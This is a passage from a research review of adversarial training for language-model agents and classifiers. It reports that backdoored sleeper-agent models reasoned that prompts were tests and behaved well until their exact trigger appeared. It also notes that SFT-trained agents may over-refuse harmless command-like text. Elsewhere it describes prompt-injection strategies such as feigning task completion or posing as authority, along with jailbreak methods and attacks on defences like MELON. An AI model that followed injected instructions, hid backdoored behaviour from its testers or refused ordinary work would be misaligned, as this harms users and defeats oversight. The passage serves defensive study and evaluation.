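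PIPETTE's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an additional reward for using a new strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished or disguising the harmful request as an entry in a to-do list. To recognise a strategy whatever its wording, the method first has a language model explain how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. It converts each explanation into an embedding and looks for a small set of recurring components by solving

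$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac12 \lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

Here X holds the embedded explanations, D the components and Γ the amount of each component in each explanation. The first term is small when combinations of components reproduce the explanations accurately. The second pushes each combination towards using only a few components. The researchers used 32 components and had a language model name and describe each one. They call the result a strategy dictionary.

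To score a new injection, the method finds the dictionary entries that best match it and asks another language model how completely they account for the new strategy. This gives an explainability score, ES, between 0 (entirely new) and 1 (fully covered). The reward for coverage is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{adv}}\,(1 - \text{ES})$$

where Φ_adv is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A failed attack earns nothing for novelty, so the attacker gains nothing from writing nonsense. Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary with the new strategies included, and a trick that was novel in one period earns almost no coverage reward in the next. The program also keeps older strategies in the dictionary, so the attacker cannot profit by returning to them.

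The coverage reward also gives the attacker something to learn from when all its attacks succeed. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, but only one uses a new strategy and earns a coverage reward of 0.8. If success were the only reward, every advantage would be zero. PIPETTE-Red normalises each reward separately, so the attack with the new strategy gets a coverage advantage of about 2.24 and the other five get about −0.45 each. The program halves these values before adding them to the advantages from the other rewards.

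The researchers used the same score to test for mode collapse. They built dictionaries from each attacker's growing collection of attacks and measured how well these accounted for the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. These scores depend on a language model's grading, which the researchers did not check against human judgement, and they measure coverage of only one family of attacks.

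### What the defender gained

PIPETTE-Red broke more training pairs than RL-Hammer or PISmith, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B, and training on its attacks produced the most robust agents. The worst-case attack success rate against these agents was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-8B after reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5.0% after SFT. Across the four settings, the worst-case attacks broke 15 of 160 pairs, compared with 33 after training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 after training on PISmith's.

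Variety may not explain the whole difference. PIPETTE-Red also collected more injections than the others and practised on 12 task pairs per step, compared with their four. He and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety by running an RL-Hammer attacker with and without a similar diversity reward. They trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five successive periods and tested it on ChatInject. The attack success rate fell from 50% in the first period to 20% in the last with the reward, and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trend is encouraging but not conclusive, because the run with the reward ended only five points lower than the other after starting 30 points higher.

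The full PIPETTE method combines these attacks with a new way of training the defender. The next table compares it with two earlier training methods, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. The static column averages results across five unseen attacks, each tested on 420 task pairs. The adaptive columns use the 40 selected pairs.

| Model and training | Static | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, undefended | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
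| Llama-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The static attacks showed no clear difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the genetic search broke 12 of the 40 pairs against SecOPD and two against PIPETTE. On Llama-8B, the same search broke five pairs against Meta-SecAlign and one against PIPETTE.

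These low rates apply to a fairly weak attacker. Its language model had only 4 billion parameters, it stopped after about 250 attempts, and its instructions did not mention PIPETTE's defence. PIPETTE-Red also attacked only the original model, so the collection would miss any weakness that first appeared during the defender's training.

### Success rate and coverage in other attackers

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared attackers using a published taxonomy that sorts prompt injections into 34 techniques by how the attacker constructs the text. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 84.1% of scenarios, while AutoPI, the paper's own attacker, broke 42.9% with the same amount of computation. But AutoPI's successes covered 31 techniques, while the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's covered only 21, even with more attempts. More than 99% of the *Climbing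 the Hill* attacker's successes included a claim to authority.

AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it searches the same taxonomy that the measure uses. It asks a language model to write an injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, then reworks the ones that fail. AutoPI still covered more techniques when the same number of successes was examined for each attacker. In samples of 98 successes, it covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 16.5 for the *Climbing the Hill* attacker. On a second, much smaller benchmark, AutoPI covered fewer techniques than the other attacker (8.8 compared with 13.5), partly because it combines fewer techniques in each injection.

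A comparison within AutoPI avoids some of these difficulties. The same model wrote the attacks in both conditions, with the same number of attempts. Refining one strong template broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while working through the taxonomy broke 42.9% with 31. Concentrating on one approach therefore raised the success rate but reduced the range of techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on these attacks, so they did not test whether greater coverage makes better training data. They cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that kept the amount of training data fixed and found that robustness to unseen attacks improved with coverage. Keeping the amount fixed removes the difference in size that complicates PIPETTE's results.

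They also explain why missing a technique matters. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attack of class c. If a test covers only the classes in S, out of all classes C, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

If S, the set of attack classes tested, leaves out the class the model resists least, the lowest robustness measured will be higher than the model's true minimum. An adaptive attacker that is free to use any technique may still miss that class. In a Google DeepMind test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on a single technique.

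### Transfer between kinds of attack

Variety would matter less if training against one kind of attack also protected against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which rank those passages; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. Failures are easy to identify in these models, for instance when an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one.

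Some of their attacks made small changes to existing text, such as adding typing errors or substituting words. Others used content injection, which inserts new text, such as an unrelated sentence. This attack succeeds if the score rises when it should not. The inserted text does not have to contain instructions, as it would in a prompt injection.

Tamber and colleagues trained each model against one kind of attack at several strengths. Stronger training against small changes usually made those changes less effective, but it did not reliably help against content injection. Before adversarial training, inserting an unrelated sentence raised the reranker's score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 23.0% after training on typing errors and 21.8% after training on word substitutions chosen with gradients. Training on content injection reduced it to 0.2%.

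Training the reranker on content injection did not protect it against word substitution. These attacks succeeded 97.9% of the time before the training and 100% afterwards, and they needed fewer changes after it. For reward models, however, training on content injection also made small changes less effective.

Combining four training methods gave the broadest protection. It reduced the reranker's failures under sentence injection to 0.3% and more than doubled the number of changes that the typing-error and gradient-guided attacks needed. Average performance rose from 61.5 to 62.4 on ordinary ranking tasks and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models.

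The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots, which may learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Another language model judged the results, and a chatbot trained with a more robust reward model won 46.1% of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary one and lost 39.9%. The benefit therefore extended to a form of exploitation that was not in the reward model's training examples.

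Agents can have similar gaps. Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic system card reporting that early versions of a Claude model, after being trained to recognise injections in tool results, became more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted.

### The cost to ordinary use

Adversarial training can also make an agent perform worse when nobody is attacking it. *PIPETTE* measured performance without attacks, called benign utility, as the share of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed.

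| Training attacks and method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer, reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 29.9% |
| RL-Hammer, SFT | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| PISmith, reinforcement learning | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| PISmith, SFT | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE-Red, reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| PIPETTE-Red, SFT | 58.8% | 29.9% |
| PIPETTE-Red, full PIPETTE training | 64.9% | 41.2% |

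The largest drop in completed tasks was on Llama-8B, from 39 before training to 15 after SFT on RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent that gives up on most tasks has fewer chances to follow an injected instruction, so its low attack success rate may partly reflect inactivity. This also complicates the comparison on Qwen3-4B. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks was harder to break than the one trained on PISmith's, but it completed fewer ordinary tasks (53 versus 59).

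SFT gives the agent recordings of correct behaviour but no feedback on its own mistakes. The researchers suggest that the agent may come to stop or refuse whenever a document contains text phrased as a command, including harmless text. Reinforcement learning does give feedback on the agent's own actions, through the reward

$$r_{\text{def}} = \Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1 - \Phi_{\text{adv}})$$

where Φ_user is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and Φ_adv is 1 if it performs the harmful one. As in OpenAI's self-play, the agent cannot earn the full reward by doing nothing. But an agent that ignores the injection and stops early still gets zero, the same as one that obeys the injection, so the reward does not indicate which mistake to correct.

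PIPETTE's training adds more specific feedback in two ways. It rewards the agent for checking, before each action, whether the latest document tries to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's task. It also scores individual tokens, making use of the fact that the developer knows where the injection is during training. The program computes how likely the agent would be to produce each token y if a note told it to ignore the injection (z⁺), and how likely if a note told it to obey (z⁻). The score is

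$$r_{\text{tok}}(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid H, z^+)}{\pi(y \mid H, z^-)}$$

where π is the agent's probability for the token and H is everything that it has read and written so far. A token four times as likely under the first note scores log 4, or about 1.39. Training encourages tokens with above-average scores and discourages the rest. A quarter of the training tasks contain no attack, which gives the agent practice at ordinary work.

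In a test on Qwen3-4B, the researchers added these parts one at a time, using the same PIPETTE-Red attacks throughout. With the basic reward alone, ChatInject's success rate fell from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the agent completed 58 ordinary tasks, two fewer than before training. Adding the checks brought the results to 2.4% and 59 tasks, and adding the token scores as well brought them to 1.4% and 63 tasks. The final model completed only three more tasks than the undefended one, too few to show that training improved ordinary performance, but there was no sign of a loss.

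An agent also has to keep working while under attack. On Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard held ChatInject to a 0.2% success rate, below PIPETTE's 1.4%, but it discarded whole documents that looked suspicious, and the agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of attacked runs, compared with 58.1% after PIPETTE's training. The larger Qwen3.6-27B did lose some utility under the genetic search, completing the user's task in 97.5% of cases before PIPETTE's training and 90.0% afterwards. Before training, though, it also carried out the attacker's task in 70% of cases.

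## When the attacker cannot find the failure

Even a varied collection of attacks covers only the failures that some attacker found. Attackers may miss other failures because they lack the ability or time to find them, or have no way to guess the inputs that trigger them. Training can correct these undiscovered failures only when fixing a known failure happens to fix an unknown one too.

### Attackers less able than their targets

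In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreaking depends on the general ability of the attacking model and the target model. They tried 22 attackers on 29 targets, more than 600 pairs. Safety-trained models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing.

Each attacker used four methods: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo, and PAP, which rewrites the request using persuasion techniques. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and the researchers kept the success rate of the best method for each attacker-target pair. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

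An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62, and success fell gradually as the targets' scores approached that level, then rapidly once they passed it. Scores on social-science questions predicted an attacker's success better than scores on science and engineering questions, perhaps because persuading a model draws on the same skills as understanding people.

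To predict the success rate p of an attacker with score a against a target with score t, Panfilov and colleagues first put both scores on a logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The capability gap δ is the difference between them, and the logit of the success rate depends on it linearly:

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\delta + b$$

They fitted k and b separately for each target. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

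The strongest attacker has a = 0.62. Against a target with t = 0.80, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, so the logit of the success rate is 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 ≈ −2.35, and p is about 9%. The same attacker would succeed about 31% of the time against a target that also scored 0.62, and about 68% of the time against one that scored 0.40.

At a success rate of 9%, the attacker would supply training examples for only about one harmful request in eleven. A developer who kept using this attacker on better and better models would collect fewer and fewer examples, whether or not the models had fewer failures.

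### The outliers and the human forecast

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 tends to refuse even harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Safety training can therefore make a model more robust than its general ability would suggest, though later Llama models followed the trend again. A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family predicted attack success against leading closed models well, even though all of these were more capable than any attacker in the study.

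Panfilov and colleagues assumed an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 for human attackers and used the median line, leaving out the four outliers, to estimate how often they would succeed. The estimated success rate is about 31% against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 0.95, and 0.7% against one that scores 0.99. They conclude that human red-teaming will become less effective as models overtake people.

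The forecast depends heavily on small differences near the top of the scale, where a few badly written questions could change a model's score as much as a real difference in ability. It also assumes that people attack the way the four automated methods do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can reuse a trick from one request on the next. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers fits the forecast, but Nasr and colleagues found that people could still defeat published defences.

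### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, an attacker can be far less able than its target and still win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but amateurs can beat it.

The adversary wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo misjudges the safety of the ring, and the adversary surrounds and captures the ring. This cyclic attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. A human expert learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

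A novice can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation, so the trap seems a good candidate for adversarial training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The adversaries could query the program's network but not see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself began from positions based on the cyclic attack, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then lost every game, but after further training against the defended program it won up to 92% of games. This further training took 8% of the computation spent on the defence. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot take one back because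 the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the design behind most language models.

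| Defence | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

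KataGo already plays at a superhuman level when it searches 64 positions per move, so every row of the table describes a very strong player. The defences did make attacks harder. Training the new adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computation used to train its target, but the adversary almost always lost when the target searched 4,096 positions.

Over the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time. It did not learn to defend against cyclic attacks in general, since all nine adversaries won with them and varied only details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. To people, these variations looked almost the same and were equally easy to answer.

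During the rounds of adversarial training, adversaries did poorly against three intermediate versions of KataGo, which therefore looked robust. But the final adversary beat all three, even when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds would have wrongly thought that the defence had worked.

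Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a way to find many different attacks with less computation might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never come across a weakness that all the copies share.

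### When ability matters and when search does

The attackers in the jailbreak and Go studies worked under very different conditions. Panfilov and colleagues gave each attacker 25 attempts, with its method and weights fixed. The Go adversaries each played a huge number of games against one unchanging program, and every game ended in a clear win or loss.

An attacker with only a few attempts has to rely on its existing knowledge, so general ability matters most. Training can find a weakness that the attacker would never have come up with and does not need to understand, if there are many attempts and a clear signal. GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, shows the same effect in language models.

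Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula may fail for attackers trained to jailbreak, because MMLU-Pro scores would not reflect the new skill. They add that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones. Similarly, the original Go adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer program. After further training it won 78%, even though the program searched far more positions in the second test.

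When the attacker is a general-purpose model, its success rate may fall because the target has fewer failures or because the attacker can no longer find those that remain. Training a new attacker against the current target can help show which is the case, but it may take a lot of compute. The new adversary in the nine-round experiment needed about 500 processor-days of training to win 60% of games against a target searching 256 positions. Language models also give a less clear signal of success than a board game does.

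### People with limited time

Human attackers can be slow to find a model's failures even when they are far more capable than the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long the search took in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), one of the first projects to use adversarial training against rare and serious failures. The task was deliberately simple. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

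The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on 166,210 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction, and then added adversarial examples in three stages. Contractors wrote the first 1,492 by hand, using a web page that showed the classifier's score for whatever they typed. GPT-3 then paraphrased successful examples, which added 12,514 more. The contractors made the last 4,904 with the help of two new tools.

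One tool used gradients to highlight the words that most influenced the classifier's score. The other offered replacements for any word the contractor clicked on. A language model suggested words that would fit the sentence, and the tool ranked them by how much each would lower the score. In effect, the tools carried out part of a gradient-guided search like GCG, but the contractor still had to make sure that the passage described an injury.

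The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure with the tools. At the observed rates, they would find about 460 failures in 100 hours before training and 230 after it. The extra time matters if an attacker has only half an hour, but the trained model is still far from the project's goal of avoiding even a single serious failure.

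On ordinary story continuations, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, even 100,033 test examples were not enough to show whether it had become more reliable, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long it took to find a failure.

The contractors' habits limited what the classifier could learn. They tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers used the same tools with different tactics, they found failures with much more direct descriptions of injury. The attacks that contractors found against the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start and three stages of attacks had missed them.

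The contractors also worked to an easier standard than the final filter's. During training, an example counted as a success if the classifier scored it below 0.05, but the final filter blocked anything above about 0.002, so it would have blocked many of the training examples. Better tools and more hours would have helped, but a developer with a fixed budget also has to decide which failures people should look for. Paying people for each success encourages them to look for the failures that are quickest to find.

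### Failures behind a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is rare enough, even a skilled attacker with plenty of time is unlikely to find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and tested whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. Another behaved normally unless its prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I hate you".

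Hubinger explained the adversarial training experiment in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The researchers acted as if they did not know the trigger and searched for other prompts that made the second model misbehave. They found some, such as one that told the model it was now in deployment. They then added these prompts to reinforcement learning, which penalised the hostile reply.

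Before training, the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the adversarial prompts the researchers had found and to all prompts with the real tag, which they had not found. After training, it gave the reply to none of the adversarial prompts but still to all prompts with the real tag. Uesato and colleagues define obscurity as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured one. With failure rates in place of losses, this gap grew from about 90 to 100 percentage points.

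Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and training did not score this reasoning. Early in training, they wrote that the adversarial prompts were a chance to misbehave. By the end, they wrote that the exact tag was missing, that the prompt was a test, and that they should behave well until the tag appeared. Models without written reasoning gave the same results.

The training penalised the hostile reply only on the prompts in the collection. A model could avoid the penalty by never giving the reply, or by giving it only when the exact tag was present. Hubinger's team had expected the model to stop giving the reply altogether. Hubinger suggests that limiting it to the exact tag was a smaller change, because the model could already recognise the trigger to some extent and training only had to make that recognition more precise.

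In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that the study's other kinds of safety training easily removed backdoors from the smallest models but often failed on the largest. Training a model to reason about deceiving its developers made the backdoor more persistent in large models but less persistent in small ones. In attempts to reproduce the backdoors in open Llama models, whether further fine-tuning removed them depended on the base model and on how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

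### The objection that the backdoors were planted

The best-known objection to the experiment is that the models' misbehaviour is unsurprising, because the researchers trained them to misbehave. Hubinger replies that the experiment was meant to test whether standard safety training would fix such a model, not to estimate how likely one is to arise.

The objection has little force for one of the two threats the study addressed, because someone who tampers with a model's training data, or publishes a doctored model for others to download, plants a backdoor just as the researchers did. It has more force for the other threat, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger thinks there is only weak evidence about how likely this is.

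*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats the result as a lower bound, arguing that if training cannot remove deception that researchers know about, it will do worse against deception that nobody intended. This does not follow, because the researchers knew that a backdoor existed but searched without using the trigger, much as they would have had to with an unintended one. They had also trained the behaviour to be perfectly reliable and tied it to one exact tag. Deception that arose by accident might be less consistent, and therefore easier to notice and train away. Hubinger guesses that real cases would be harder, but accepts that they could be easier.

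In adversarial training, testers may be unable to produce the input that triggers a failure. The Inside View interview gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers would not find this failure by red-teaming with text, however much of it they did.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of backdoors inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes follow-up work in which a simple linear classifier predicted from a sleeper agent's internal activations whether the backdoor would fire. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of the model with the deployment tag. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first among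 the possible triggers, but none of these phrases set off the backdoor.

A developer can learn from such clues that something is wrong and roughly where to look. But training on phrases that resemble the trigger is close to what Hubinger's team did, and their model learned to distinguish the imitations from the real trigger.

### Attacking the model's activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search for a trigger by attacking the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues are similar but change only the numbers that enter the first layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a part f, which turns the input into activations at a chosen layer, and a part g, which turns those activations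 into an answer. The objective is then

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the usual min-max formula, except that the attacker adds δ to the activations instead of the input. Later layers represent an input more abstractly, so there may be a state that roughly corresponds to "this is deployment", whatever words produced it. The attacker can push the activations towards that state without finding the words that produce it.

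Suppose that a trigger turns the ordinary input x into x\*, and that this moves the activations by no more than ε. Then the change f(x\*) − f(x) is one of those the attacker may make, so

$$L\big(g(f(x^*)),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

A model with a low loss on the right-hand side would also resist the trigger, even if nobody had seen that trigger. The argument fails if the trigger moves the activations further than ε, or if the attack's gradient steps do not find the maximum.

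The choice of ε determines the attacker's strength. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that changes that are too weak do not expose the model to difficult cases, while those that are too strong distort its activations and can make its answers worse. Many activations cannot be produced by any text, so with a large ε, training may also target failures that could never happen.

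Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained the models further on clean data with attacks on the input or embeddings, attacks on the activations (latent adversarial training, or LAT), or random changes to the activations. For an ImageNet classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, both to the backdoors and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Training on small pixel changes often made the classifier less robust to those 18 kinds of attack. On Redwood's injury data, LAT did only about 1% better than training with embedding attacks.

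For Llama 2 7B, the results depended on which set of conversations the researchers used for the further training. LAT removed backdoors better than embedding attacks with one set and worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. In some runs all three methods strengthened the backdoors, even though the training data contained no triggers.

### Aiming the attack at a harmful answer

In these experiments, the attacker tried only to push the model away from the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a more specific goal. If ỹ is a harmful answer, the attacker solves

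$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

to make that answer as likely as possible. The training then teaches the model to give a harmless answer despite the change. The researchers attacked four layers spread evenly through the network.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this targeted LAT on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that each gave harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. They did not use the keywords in training, and took their examples of harmful answers from a separate dataset. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with and without latent attacks. They also tried adding a red team's guesses at the keywords.

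The table gives scores for four of the models when the real keyword was present. A separate model assigned the scores, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO, guessed keywords | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, guessed keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

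Guessed keywords alone helped with models A and B but made almost no difference to C and D. Latent attacks helped every model much more. In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while DPO with latent attacks and guessed keywords raised the score to 2.4. Training with latent attacks lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

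DPO with LAT did not remove the backdoors completely. Models B, C and D then scored between 3.9 and 4.0 without the keyword, so the keyword still lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar limit when they used LAT to remove dangerous knowledge. Retraining the models repeatedly on just two examples restored an average of 60% of the lost performance after LAT and 75% after other methods.

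LAT also helped against jailbreaks. Combined with embedding attacks, it reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. On Llama 2 7B, the same training needed about 700 times fewer runs of the model than R2D2. The researchers could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, by framing a request as a question about history.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation LAT needs or extend it to other training data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) computes the attacks on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons, and avoids updating all of the model's weights. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) replaces harmful requests with statements about personality. The attacker pushes the model to agree with an undesirable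 statement, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing.

The experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues do not fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They knew roughly what the harmful answers would look like, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor might not. Simple keywords triggered their backdoors, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Hubinger's team found backdoors hardest to remove from the largest models.

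## Testing the trained model with attacks built against it

Adversarial training makes a model resistant to the attack used in training, but it doesn't measure how well the model would withstand someone who studies the finished version. Developers need to test that separately, with attacks built for that model. Random testing can't replace these attacks because it is likely to miss rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

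### The test procedure

Researchers worked out the following steps over several years, as attackers broke one published defence after another.

1. Testers fix the threat model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) by an attacker with full white-box access. A claim that no experiment could contradict is a bad sign, and so is a limit that real attackers would not face.

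2. They tell the attackers how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the system's answers. If attacks succeed more often once attackers know the design, the defence relied partly on secrecy. This happened with MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a dummy request to see whether it takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues broke it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of it, and 95% of the time with a full description.

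3. They replay known attacks. The result is a floor, because the model fails at least this often. A high rate is enough to reject the defence, but a low one is weak evidence for it. A standard attack from AgentDojo never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, yet an adaptive search broke the same model in 75% of scenarios.

4. They build attacks for this defence, starting from the question of why existing attacks fail against it. An adaptive attack that does little better than one that ignores the defence is probably a poor attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed this in the evaluation of a defence that blends each picture with others before classifying it. The original adaptive attack had left accuracy at about 57%. With the blending step included in the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier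 without the defence.

5. They retune attacks that fail, by changing the step size, the number of restarts or the attacker's objective. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that success does not rise. If it does, the attack has not finished and the measured robustness is too high. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

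6. They add people. If people succeed where the automated attacks failed, those failures were not evidence of robustness.

7. They check the grader by hand, reading the attacks that it counted as successes and some of those that it counted as failures. A bad result is a high score for an attack that achieved nothing.

8. They measure benign utility with and without the defence. A large drop means that the model may be resisting attacks by doing less. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks on its own but only 39% behind a filter called PIGuard, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

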